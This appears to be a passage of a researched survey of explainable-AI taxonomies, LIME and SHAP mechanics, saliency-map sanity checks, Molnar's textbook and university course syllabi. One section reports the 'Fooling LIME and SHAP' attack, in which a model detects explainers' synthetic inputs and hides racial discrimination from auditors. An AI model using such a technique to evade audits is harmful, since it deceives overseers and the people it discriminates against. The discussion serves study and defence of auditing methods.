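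Researchers applied even the three classes from 1995 inconsistently. DeepRED, a method from 2016, extracts a decision tree at each layer of a deep network and merges the resulting rules. Ras and colleagues and El Mekkaoui and colleagues called it decompositional, but Gesina Schwalbe and Bettina Finzel called it eclectic in a later survey. Al Iqbal described an older technique, Validity Interval Analysis, as pedagogical, but El Mekkaoui and colleagues classed it as eclectic. One reason is that the definitions varied. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call a method eclectic if it examines the network's units but extracts rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Schwalbe and Finzel call a method eclectic if it needs parts of the model's intermediate output but not its full architecture. DeepRED works from the layers' outputs, so it meets the second definition but not the first.

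### Surveys of the surveys

By 2021 there were so many surveys that researchers had begun to review them. Giulia Vilone and Luca Longo examined 53 in 2020. In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge the taxonomies into one.

They searched Google Scholar for work published between 2010 and 2021, once for taxonomies and once for general surveys. For each search they read up to 300 titles, then the abstracts of the promising papers, and followed references to further reviews. This gave them more than 70 surveys, most of them from 2019 or later. They described more than 50 in detail, which they chose mainly for their citations or general interest, and collected every property by which the authors had sorted methods. After identifying synonyms, they arranged the properties in the order in which someone would build an explanation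 system:

1. **Problem definition** covers the task, the type of data and how interpretable the original model is.
2. **The explanator**, meaning the component that produces explanations, has properties such as the inputs it requires, the form of its output and whether users can interact with it.
3. **Metrics** are the ways of testing the result, for which they adopted the three levels of Doshi-Velez and Kim.

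This scheme classifies LIME by several properties instead of putting it in a single class. LIME is post hoc, applies to any model and explains one prediction at a time. This approach avoids most of the conflicts among earlier taxonomies, but merging their terms removed some distinctions. Schwalbe and Finzel listed "pedagogical" as another name for methods that apply to any model, and they treated "portability" and "translucency" as synonyms, although Andrews and colleagues had made those two separate criteria.

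The definitions of other terms differed too much to merge. Guidotti and colleagues used "comprehensibility" as another word for interpretability. Schwalbe and Finzel also required a comprehensible system to let people explore its explanations step by step or correct the model, so a method that Guidotti and colleagues would call comprehensible might not qualify under this definition. Gilpin and colleagues preferred "explainability", by which they meant an interpretable account that is also complete enough to answer questions and withstand an audit.

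Schwalbe and Finzel called their taxonomy complete with respect to the literature they had found. The journal received their paper in March 2021, a first version appeared that May as *XAI Method Properties*, and the journal published the paper online in January 2023. It covered surveys only up to the beginning of 2021, and the literature kept growing while they worked, so it was about two years out of date on publication.

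In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith (2022) examined eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 to find out why taxonomies of explanation methods conflicted. He found that the papers used different criteria. Some classified a method by how it gets information out of the model, and others by what it produces. A third group used several independent dimensions, and a fourth mixed all of these in one tree. LIME would fall into a different class depending on whether it is classified by how it works, which is by making small changes to the input, by its product, which is a simple imitation model, or by what the user sees, which is a list of important features.

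Speith's other explanation was that authors often present categories as mutually exclusive when they are not. In a tree with separate branches for simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation, a heat map for one photograph could go on at least three branches. He thought several taxonomies could coexist because they suit different readers. A developer may want to know how methods work, while someone building an application needs to know what its users will see. But newcomers can't tell whether taxonomies differ because of a disagreement or only because they serve different purposes.

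The eleven papers shared three distinctions: whether interpretability is built into the model or added afterwards, whether a method applies to any model or only some, and whether it explains one prediction or all of them. Beyond these, authors could add almost any dimension they liked, and one paper had more than 30. Speith proposed a database of methods, a decision tree for choosing among them, and a taxonomy that would combine the existing ones. The database seems the most promising, because each entry can have as many labels as it needs.

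Buchholz (2022), in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, traced the disagreement to the purpose of explanation. Authors differed on what to explain, to whom, how, and why, and he argued that different ends call for different means. If so, a single ranking of methods would be a mistake, and no one could choose a method from a taxonomy that leaves out the user and the goal.

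### Rudin's objection

All these surveys gave post hoc explanation a central place. In Guidotti and colleagues' table, 42 of the 54 methods explain or inspect an existing model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had helped invent some of the other twelve methods, argued that post hoc explanation was the wrong priority for important decisions.

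Part of her argument is that any explanation simpler than the black box must be wrong somewhere, because one with perfect fidelity would be equivalent to the black box, and people could use the explanation on its own. The tree that agrees with the bank's network on 94% of letters misdescribes it for the other 6%, and a customer whose letter is among those gets a false reason. Even when the two agree, they may have reached the same label in different ways. Such errors may be tolerable for sorting letters, but Rudin was writing about bail, parole and medical treatment.

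Rudin also denied that people have to give up accuracy to get an interpretable model. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk about twice as often as white ones. Rudin and her colleagues produced a model that was about as accurate as COMPAS and used only a few rules about age, sex and past offences. She argued that such models should be common, because if many different models fit a data set almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

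Rudin and five colleagues turned the objection into a research programme in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2022). The ten challenges were:

1. finding the best possible small decision trees and other sparse logical models
2. finding the best scoring systems, in which a user adds up a few whole-number points
3. constraining additive models, which sum a separate contribution from each input, so that people can read them more easily
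4. improving models that reason from similar past cases
5. training neural networks whose internal units each correspond to a concept chosen in advance
6. doing the same when nobody has specified the concepts
7. reducing complex data to two or three dimensions so that people can see its structure
8. building physical laws or causal knowledge into models
9. describing the whole set of models that fit the data about equally well
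10. making reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, interpretable

The list codifies a different set of topics from the surveys. It leaves out improving LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, which much of explainable AI research focused on. However, its challenge about unnamed concepts is close to what mechanistic interpretability researchers later attempted with sparse autoencoders, although they applied these to already trained networks.

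Many researchers still assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, according to Speith, who mentions Rudin's dissent in a footnote. In his summary, she holds that interpretable models can solve most if not all problems satisfactorily, given enough time and expertise. A small hospital, however, may have neither. Like Lipton, Speith doubts that people can follow interpretable models once they grow large, and he adds that these large models may themselves need post hoc explanations.

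The type of data also matters. Rudin's best examples use tables, in which columns such as age already mean something to people. Guidotti and colleagues noted that the recognised interpretable models can't be applied directly to images and text. Rudin's group addressed this limitation with networks such as ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with patches from known examples. Its explanation might be that the beak looks like a sparrow's. But a deep network still computes how similar the patches are, so part of the reasoning remains hidden. Schwalbe and Finzel classified ProtoPNet as self-explaining, in a different branch from rule lists and small trees.

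Post hoc methods are also useful when the investigator has no say in the choice of model. ProPublica's journalists couldn't replace COMPAS and had to study it from outside, and a regulator who examines a bank's software is in the same position. This is a good reason for auditors to use the methods, but it doesn't justify a court or company choosing an opaque model when an equally accurate simple one is available. Gilpin and colleagues accepted some of the ethical criticism, and considered it fundamentally unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people can't understand. They proposed offering descriptions at several levels of detail, so that users could trade simplicity for accuracy.

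Rudin's objection is therefore most convincing for important decisions based on tabular data, where the developer is free to choose the model. It is weaker for images and text, and doesn't apply to outside audits. Surveys mostly incorporated it by treating interpretable models as one category of method. Schwalbe and Finzel credited her 2019 paper with helping to turn the field towards users, but interpretable models are one of four options in their taxonomy.

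### Partial convergence after 2022

The three distinctions that Speith found in all eleven papers have lasted. In 2023, El Mekkaoui and colleagues used them, along with the criteria from 1995, to reclassify three decades of rule extraction. The distinctions describe what a method needs and how much it covers, which is easy to check. An author can use them without taking a position on what makes an explanation good.

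There has been less progress on that question. In 2024, Longo and 18 co-authors, including Guidotti and Speith, published a manifesto for explainable AI that listed more than two dozen open problems in nine groups, one of which was about clarifying the field's concepts. People who had proposed or reviewed competing taxonomies could thus agree on which problems were unresolved. The 2026 position paper still found no consensus on what constitutes an explanation, the same conclusion Guidotti and colleagues had reached eight years earlier.

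## The online book Interpretable Machine Learning

In 2017, Christoph Molnar was working four days a week as a statistician in clinical research and spending the fifth on his own projects. One was to learn about interpretability, so he looked for a book. He found research papers and a few blog posts, but "No books, no tutorials, no overview papers, nothing", as he recalls in the *Preface by the Author* to his second edition. He was nearly right, since the rule-extraction surveys of the 1990s dealt with an older family of methods and Guidotti and colleagues' survey did not come out until February 2018.

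Molnar began writing *Interpretable Machine Learning*, the book he had been looking for, a few months before he started a doctorate on the same subject. He learned the field by explaining it and became a researcher in it afterwards, whereas Fleck's general experts know a field before they condense it for students.

### Dates and editions

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the book's repository to 22 March 2017. In January 2019, Molnar told Len Epp, a co-founder of the publishing site Leanpub, how he had released it (*Christoph Molnar, Author of Interpretable Machine Learning*). He put a few chapters on a website, announced them on Twitter and was surprised by how many people read them. Later he also sold the unfinished book through Leanpub. The changelog shows how it grew:

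| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14 August 2018 | Chapters on counterfactual explanations, decision rules, prototypes, adversarial examples and influential training cases |
| 0.6 | 2 November 2018 | Accumulated local effects plots, which show how a feature changes predictions and cope better with correlated features |
| 0.7 | 21 November 2018 | A warning that Shapley values require independent features |
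| 1.0 | 21 February 2019 | Proofreading and polishing of the first complete version |
| 2.0 (second edition) | 4 March 2022 | Chapters on SHAP, anchors (if-then rules for single predictions) and feature visualisation; a new section on neural networks |
| Third edition | 13 March 2025 | Chapters on the goals of interpretability and on two simple methods; a shorter introduction; new example data |

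Molnar (2022) compares developing his book to developing software. Anyone can read it for free, report an error on GitHub or suggest a correction. Verena Haunschmid contributed the section on using LIME with images. The licence allows non-commercial copies and adaptations under the same terms. A publisher's textbook normally goes through an editor and reviewers and then stays fixed until the next edition, whereas the website changes between editions. A chapter listed under version 2.0 may therefore have been online well before March 2022, which makes it hard to say exactly when any one chapter was first published. A student who cites the website may also find different text there a year later.

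The changelog also records mistakes that would have stayed in a printed book for years. In the second edition, Molnar corrected an example of logistic regression in which the model predicted "healthy" but the text interpreted its weights as if it predicted "cancer". For the third, he replaced the cancer data with measurements of penguins. He had coded the cancer outcome the wrong way round, so every interpretation of those data was reversed, though evidently still plausible enough to stay in the book until then.

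In the third edition's *Introduction*, Molnar writes that keeping up with every new publication would be "madness and simply impossible". He therefore covers established methods and basic concepts, which should also help readers judge new papers. This focus on established methods fits the 2025 edition better than the first drafts, because even the central methods were new when he began. LIME dates from 2016, and the paper that introduced SHAP appeared in May 2017, two months after he created the repository. By 2025, researchers had used and criticised both methods for years.

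### The book's main division

Molnar starts with interpretable models, such as linear regression and short decision trees. Most of the book covers model-agnostic methods, which work on any model because they only require changing its inputs and observing its outputs. He divides these into local methods, which explain individual predictions, and global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour. A smaller part covers neural networks.

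The same distinctions appear in nearly all the taxonomies that Speith compared. Molnar used them to set an order of study. He recommends that beginners read the introductory chapters and then look up methods as they need them. A typical method chapter starts with a summary and an explanation without mathematics, then gives the theory, an example with real data, strengths and limitations, and the available software. Readers can so compare LIME with SHAP under the same headings, which is difficult with the original papers.

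In the second edition's chapter *Interpretability*, Christoph Molnar offers two definitions of the term: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. These are not equivalent, since someone may learn to predict a model from long experience without knowing why it behaves as it does. Molnar also uses "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably.

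Some of the vocabulary settled after Molnar had started the book. For the third edition, he renamed "Local Surrogate (LIME)" to "LIME" and "Pixel Attribution (Saliency Maps)" to "Saliency Maps" because the shorter names were more established. In these cases he adopted the usage of researchers and practitioners, the opposite of what Fleck would predict.

### How LIME fits a local model

The simple model that LIME fits around one case is called a surrogate. In his third-edition chapter *LIME*, Molnar states the task of finding it as

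explanation(*x*) = arg min<sub>*g* ∈ *G*</sub> *L*(*f*, *g*, π<sub>*x*</sub>) + Ω(*g*)

Here *f* is the black box, *x* is the case to explain and *G* is a family of simple models, such as all linear ones. The loss *L* measures how badly a candidate *g* matches the black box on variations of *x*, and π<sub>*x*</sub> gives more weight to the variations closest to *x*. The last term, Ω(*g*), penalises complicated explanations. In practice the software minimises only the loss, and the user decides how many features the explanation may contain.

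Molnar illustrates LIME for text with a deep decision tree that detects spam among YouTube comments. The tree gives a spam probability of 0.99 to "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which has seven words counting the emoticon. LIME deletes words at random and runs the tree on what remains. A variation missing one word gets a weight of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and one missing three gets 0.57. In the five variations that Molnar prints, the probability is 0.99 with "channel!" and 0.17 without it. LIME's linear model therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight.

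Deciding what counts as close is much harder for data in tables. LIME draws a new value for each feature from a normal distribution with that feature's mean and standard deviation, so the variations cluster around the centre of the training data instead of around the case being explained. It then weights them by their distance from that case. The usual Python software sets the width of the neighbourhood at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which comes to 3 for a table with 16 columns. Molnar knows of no justification for the 0.75. In an example with one feature, he shows that changing the width can switch the feature's apparent effect from positive to negative.

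Molnar calls this the biggest problem with LIME, and his best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense. That advice is weak, because an explanation can make sense and still misdescribe the model. Explanations may also change if the user repeats the random sampling. Nine years after LIME came out, he concluded that it was promising but "still in the development phase", with many problems to solve before people could apply it safely. He calls a method established if readers will encounter it, even though he may advise them not to rely on it.

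### Shapley values with two features

The game-theoretic rule behind SHAP is the Shapley value, which treats the features as players and the prediction as the payout they share. Let *D* be the set of all *d* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*S* ⊆ *D*∖{*i*}</sub> [|*S*|! (*d* − 1 − |*S*|)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

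The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the features in *S*. The factorials make the sum an average over every order in which the features could be added. Su-In Lee (2022), one of SHAP's two inventors, explains the formula to students as this average.

Suppose a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat from its size and whether it has a garden. For one large flat with a garden, the expected predictions are:

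| Known features | Expected rent |
|---|---|
| None | €1,000 |
| Size only | €1,300 |
| Garden only | €1,100 |
| Both | €1,600 |

If size joins first, it adds €300, and the garden then adds €300. If the garden joins first, it adds €100, and size then adds €500. The two orders have equal weight, so the Shapley value of size is (300 + 500)/2 = €400, and that of the garden is (300 + 100)/2 = €200. Together they add up to the €600 difference between the average rent and the prediction for this flat. Shapley values always add up in this way, while LIME's weights need not.

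Ten features give 1,024 sets to evaluate, and each further feature doubles the number, so software usually estimates the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, a common method, fits a weighted linear model to variations of the input, as LIME does, but its weights follow from the Shapley formula, while LIME's come from a rule of thumb.

### Correlated features

Most models can't make a prediction from only some of their inputs, so someone has to define what a "size only" prediction means. The usual solution, described in LMU Munich's *Shapley Values for Local Explanations*, is to keep the size fixed and average the predictions over different values of the missing feature. This works if the two features are independent, but when they are correlated, the averages include combinations that rarely occur.

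In a hypothetical city, half the flats are small, with one room and a rent of €800, and the other half are large, with five rooms and a rent of €1,600. The average rent is €1,200, and a model predicts every rent correctly. To explain the predicted rent of a large flat with five rooms, the software also has to run the model on large flats with one room and small flats with five. No such flats exist in this city, so the training data don't determine what the model will predict for them.

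Suppose the model predicts €1,600 for the large flat with one room and €800 for the small flat with five. The expected rent is then €1,600 if only the size is known and €1,200 if only the number of rooms is known, so size gets the whole €400 and rooms get zero. If the model instead predicts €3,000 for the large flat with one room and is otherwise unchanged, the expected rent for a known size rises to €2,300, the Shapley value of size becomes €750, and that of rooms becomes −€350. A tenant would conclude that the extra rooms had lowered the rent, although the model's predictions for real flats have not changed.

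Averaging only over combinations that occur avoids the imaginary flats, but size and rooms would then get €200 each even if the model ignored the number of rooms. Researchers have defended both methods. Averaging over all combinations describes the model, including its behaviour on impossible inputs, while averaging only over those that occur describes what the features reveal in the data.

Molnar added the warning about independence in November 2018, before the book was complete. In 2020, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argued in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the attractive mathematical properties of Shapley values don't make them a suitable measure of feature importance. Molnar later wrote a separate book on SHAP, with chapters on correlation and other limitations. The dispute was still going in July 2026, when an invited talk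 at KR, a conference on knowledge representation, covered the flaws of Shapley values and proposed a corrected version called nuSHAP (*Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*).

### Saliency maps that ignore the model

One advantage of saliency maps is that people can look at them, and researchers had often judged them by whether they highlighted the right object. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is unreliable, because an edge detector, which traces outlines in a photograph without using any trained model, can produce an image that looks very similar to a saliency map.

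They proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its saliency maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps can't show how that network relates images to labels.

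The researchers ran these tests on several kinds of network, from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large image classifier. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel would alter the prediction, passed, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, failed both on its own and combined with Grad-CAM. In both cases, the maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network the researchers randomised.

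The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether one compares the scores with or without their signs, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. The outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but the signs changed almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A person looking at the picture could miss that change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questions how general the first test is. It uses images with two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should highlight only that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. It highlighted the correct object and gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the test gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. The original failure may be partly due to images in which a single object fills the frame, because a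 map of the outlines would then look much like a map of the evidence. The 2018 experiments still show that a plausible map is not enough, but a method that fails the test on one data set may pass on another.

The tests have become part of what people learn about saliency maps. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both tests among its evaluation methods, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to a new kind of image classifier. *Saliency mapping*, a chapter in a textbook published by Manning, teaches guided backpropagation and the sanity checks together. Molnar began his section on neural networks after March 2019, so the criticism was already available to him.

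### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

Auditors often rely on post hoc explanations to study a company's model from outside. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered a company that expects the audit. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial variations of real cases, which often look unlike real data. A dishonest company could therefore build a model that recognises these variations and behaves well only on them.

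Slack and colleagues built such a model from two classifiers and a detector. One classifier was deliberately discriminatory and used only race or, for one data set, sex. The other was harmless and used an irrelevant feature. The detector was trained to distinguish real cases from the variations that LIME or SHAP generates. The discriminatory classifier produced the output for cases the detector classified as real, and the harmless one did so for the rest.

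They tested the attack on defendants from the COMPAS data, American communities with high or low rates of violent crime, and German loan applicants. The two middle columns below give the share of test cases in which the attack moved the top score from race or sex to the irrelevant feature. The last column gives the share of real cases in which the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as the discriminatory classifier.

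| Data | Cases | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Same decisions (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminatory classifier in every case. For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to zero. SHAP was harder to fool, especially when the harmless classifier combined two irrelevant features. The attack then kept race from ranking first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Because Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, SHAP tends to divide that total among several features when no single one accounts for the result.

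The last column shows that fooling SHAP made the model discriminate less consistently. In the crime data, the attack succeeded every time, but a quarter of the model's decisions no longer followed race. The company would also have to guess which method the auditor would use, since a model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The discriminatory classifiers in the experiment treated every member of a group alike, so an auditor with access to real decisions could have exposed them by comparing outcomes by race, without any explanation method. Subtler discrimination would be harder to find that way.

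*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks. Molnar warns in his LIME chapter that a data scientist can manipulate the explanations to hide bias, and cites Slack and colleagues. Their experiment also illustrates Rudin's complaint that explanations of a black box may not be faithful to it. The experiment matters much less to an honest company debugging its own model, though it is a reminder that both methods rely on unrealistic inputs.

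### When explanations disagree

Even without an attacker, two methods can give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used such methods. Of them, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a past bankruptcy had counted towards refusal or against it.

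The interviewees didn't expect the numbers to match, because the methods measure different things. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. If one method's top three features are salary, debt and age, and another's are debt, salary and postcode, their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement, which also requires shared features to be in the same position, is zero.

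The researchers compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four data sets and eight models. The methods often disagreed, whether the data was tables, text or images. In a separate online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Both groups were small, but their members used the methods at work.

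Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a linear model adds €20 to the predicted rent for every square metre, and a flat has exactly the average size. LIME's weight for size will be about €20 per square metre, because it measures how the prediction responds to a change in size. The Shapley value of size will be zero, because size doesn't move this flat's prediction away from the average. LIME's weight is useful to a landlord who is considering an extension, while the Shapley value is useful to a tenant who asks why the rent is above average. Many of the participants seem to have chosen a method without such a question in mind, and a ranked list of features doesn't show which question it addresses.

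*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responds by training models so that different methods agree more about them. That would spare users from choosing between conflicting methods, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, as LIME and SHAP would be if they both relied on predictions for impossible flats. Molnar uses the same headings for every method, which at least shows readers that the methods rest on different assumptions, and he lets readers choose between them.

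### Other books on explainable AI

Patrick Hall and Navdeep Gill, of the software company H2O.ai, published *An Introduction to Machine Learning Interpretability* in 2018, before Molnar had finished his book. It is a short guide for data scientists in business, with sections on debugging and fairness. The second edition, published in October 2019, opens with the claim that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "has been broken", or perhaps never existed (O'Reilly). In his chapters, Molnar is much less optimistic about what the tools can do.

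Also in 2019, Wojciech Samek and colleagues edited *Explainable AI*, a Springer volume of chapters by different specialists, mostly about deep networks. It is closer to a collection of surveys than to a textbook. *Explanatory Model Analysis* (2021), by Przemysław Biecek and Tomasz Burzykowski, is the nearest equivalent to Molnar's book. It teaches model-agnostic methods with code in R and Python and is also free to read online.

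Serg Masís published *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*, a practical guide based on programming projects, in March 2021. Masís (2023) extended the second edition to 606 pages and added more on language models, including tools for visualising attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between words, and for finding which words led to a predicted label (*Interpretable Machine Learning with Python*). In her endorsement of a Springer textbook by Uday Kamath and John Liu, Rudin calls it the first book she has seen with "up-to-date and well-rounded coverage". Endorsements are promotional, but this one suggests that at least one leading researcher didn't think the earlier books had settled what a student should learn.

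These books mostly cover the same core topics of LIME, SHAP and simple interpretable models, but differ in how much they cover fairness, deep networks and programming. Molnar's was among the earliest and is still in use. By March 2025, its GitHub repository had 4,858 stars, which are similar to bookmarks, and other users had made 1,073 copies. On the front page of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Molnar says that researchers have cited the book thousands of times and that instructors use it in class. For example, a 2025 lecture by Claudio Silva at New York University uses the book's bicycle rental data.

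### The missing chapter on mechanistic interpretability

The third edition came out five years after Olah and colleagues began publishing their "Circuits" articles. In Molnar's table of contents, the part on neural networks covers learned features, saliency maps, concepts, adversarial examples and influential training cases. No chapter is about circuits, activation patching or sparse autoencoders. The closest is the chapter on learned features, which includes feature visualisation, the subject of Olah's 2017 work, and network dissection, which matches parts of a network to concepts people have labelled in images.

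Molnar's rule about established methods may account for some of this, but LIME was only about a year old when he started writing. The stronger reason is probably his readers, who are mainly people who make predictions from tabular data and want methods that will still work if they change the model. Mechanistic interpretability offers them little, because a circuit is specific to one network. By mid-2026, Molnar was writing a new book about foundation models for tabular data, which make predictions for a new table without further training.

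## The first university courses on explainable AI

Molnar could leave a new subject out of his book until the next edition, but university teachers draw up a reading list every time a course runs. Later lists therefore show which papers they still assigned after those papers had been criticized for years.

### The earliest courses

Köthe and Rother (2018) started a seminar on explainable machine learning at Heidelberg University in April 2018, with 29 registered students. Hima Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard, first taught the graduate course CS282BR in autumn 2019 and repeated it in the springs of 2021 and 2023. *Explainability in machine learning* (2025), a study of a course at the University of Edinburgh, calls Lakkaraju's the only formal academic course on explainable AI, but the Heidelberg seminar preceded it. There may have been even earlier courses, since old course pages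 often disappear.

Köthe and Rother let students choose from 55 papers on eleven topics. The list covered LIME, saliency maps and feature visualisation, but also image generators and methods for estimating how confident a network should be. It also included the SHAP paper, which no student presented. It included neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim, but one of the two opening talks was about experiments that test explanations on people.

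Other teachers had already fitted interpretability into broader courses. Students in *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar (CSE590a)* at the University of Washington read the LIME paper on 2 November 2016, in a term that also covered AI safety. Kim and Doshi-Velez gave a tutorial on interpretable machine learning at ICML in 2017. In spring 2018, a Harvard course on economics and computer science spent two weeks on interpretability. Vredenburgh's *Repository Entry for CS 236* describes the ethics session that followed. Small groups received real cases of opaque automated decisions. Each group had to work out what kind of explanation the case required, then propose one technical and one non-technical way to provide it.

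MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks* was a practicum of seven 90-minute sessions in January 2020, with places for 30 students. The organisers called interpretable machine learning "a quickly evolving area" and had active researchers lead the sessions. In the first lab, students worked with Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the shade of a grey patch indicates the correct digit in the training images. A network can learn to use the patch instead of the digit, and students had to understand what a trained network had learned.

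The readings for MIT's 2020 course began with papers by Doshi-Velez and Kim and by Lipton, but did not include the papers on LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods of explainable AI. One session covered how networks represent data internally. Its main readings included network dissection, and its optional readings covered probes and feature visualisation.

### The Harvard syllabus of 2023

Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the third run of Lakkaraju's course, had 49 main readings over 13 weeks and 12 optional ones.

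| Week | Topic | Years of the main readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definitions and motives | 2017–2019 |
| 2 | How people use explanations | 2019–2021 |
| 3 | Interpretable-by-design models | 2015–2017 |
| 4 | Feature attribution | 2016–2017 |
| 5 | Failures and evaluation of feature attribution | 2018–2023 |
| 6 | Counterfactual explanations | 2018–2022 |
| 7 | Attention and concepts | 2017–2019 |
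| 8 | Influential training data; interactive explanations | 2017–2022 |
| 9 | Theory; image generators | 2020–2022 |
| 10 | Robustness, privacy and fairness | 2020–2023 |
| 11 | Mechanistic interpretability | 2020–2023 |
| 12 | Large language models | 2019–2022 |
| 13 | Other large models | 2022 |

Students read the papers on LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad in week 4. (SmoothGrad makes saliency maps less speckled by averaging the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image.) In week 5, they read how Slack and colleagues had kept LIME and SHAP from revealing a model's discrimination, and how Adebayo and colleagues had tested saliency maps on randomised networks. Rudin's case against explaining black boxes was optional reading that week. The course thus presented it as a criticism of feature attribution, two weeks after covering the models Rudin recommends instead.

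Week 6 covered counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have to change for a different outcome. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been €3,000 higher. The readings also covered whether such advice still holds if the bank later updates its model or the applicant can't follow it exactly.

Mechanistic interpretability had a single week and three readings. Two were by Olah: an introduction to circuits and an essay on how to choose the units of analysis. The third presented Tracr, which converts a human-written program into the weights of a network built like a language model. Researchers know what the resulting network computes, unlike with networks trained on data, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds the right answer.

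The median main reading dates from 2020, three years before the course, but the median year is 2018 for the 27 readings of weeks 1–7 and 2022 for the 22 readings of weeks 8–13. In Cole's terms, the early weeks look like a core and the later ones like a research frontier. Fourteen of the 49 readings were from 2022 or 2023, most of them in the later weeks. These years come from the syllabus, which sometimes dates a paper later than its first appearance. For example, it gives 2021 for an experiment on whether people can follow a model, although Köthe and Rother had already assigned that paper in 2018.

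The selection also reflects Lakkaraju's own research. Lakkaraju co-wrote nine of the 49 main readings, including all four about counterfactuals and privacy that appeared after 2020. Specialists naturally teach work close to their own, and some of these papers, such as the one by Slack and colleagues, became well known in their own right. But a paper's inclusion on one such list is weak evidence that other teachers considered it essential.

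### What changed since the earlier version

*Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, a repost on the Chinese AI website Zhuanzhi, contains an earlier description of the Harvard course. Both versions start with position papers, separate interpretable models from post hoc explanations, and include prototypes, rules, counterfactuals and fairness. The 2023 course kept this outline, although more than half of its readings date from after 2019.

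Lakkaraju replaced causality and debugging with robustness and privacy among the course's connections to other subjects. She also added mechanistic interpretability, language models and image generators, and changed the subtitle to "From Simple Predictors to Complex Generative Models".

The stated purpose also changed. In the earlier description, decision makers need to understand models correctly "and consequently trust" them. By 2023, understanding was meant to help people decide whether, when and how much to rely on a model's output. Under the newer wording, someone who understands a model may trust it less. This wording also better fits the research of the intervening years, such as the experiments with fraud analysts.

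### Interpretable models at Maine

Chaofan Chen (2021) gave *COS 598* at the University of Maine the same title as the earlier Harvard course and a very similar description. Chen probably took some of the reading list from Harvard too. The Harvard syllabus consistently misspells "et al." as "et. al.", and seven of Chen's entries have the same error while the rest are correct.

Ten of the 28 lectures in Chen's course were about interpretable-by-design models, compared with one week in 13 at Harvard. Four of the ten included the mathematics needed to find good rules. One method was branch and bound, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules without examining every possible list. The program keeps the best list found so far and skips all lists that begin with certain rules once it can prove that none of them could beat it. Chen's students had to learn how researchers construct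 models that don't need an explanation from a method like LIME, which Molnar's readers can apply with a few lines of code.

The order of topics was unusual too. Chen's students studied LIME in week 2, then saliency maps and other ways of looking inside image classifiers. They read the critics, including Rudin, in week 6, and didn't reach Lipton or Doshi-Velez and Kim until week 7. By then they had seen enough methods to judge whether the definitions fitted. The disadvantage was that students had to choose a project, worth 75% of the grade, by the end of week 5, before reading anything about what interpretability means or how to test it.

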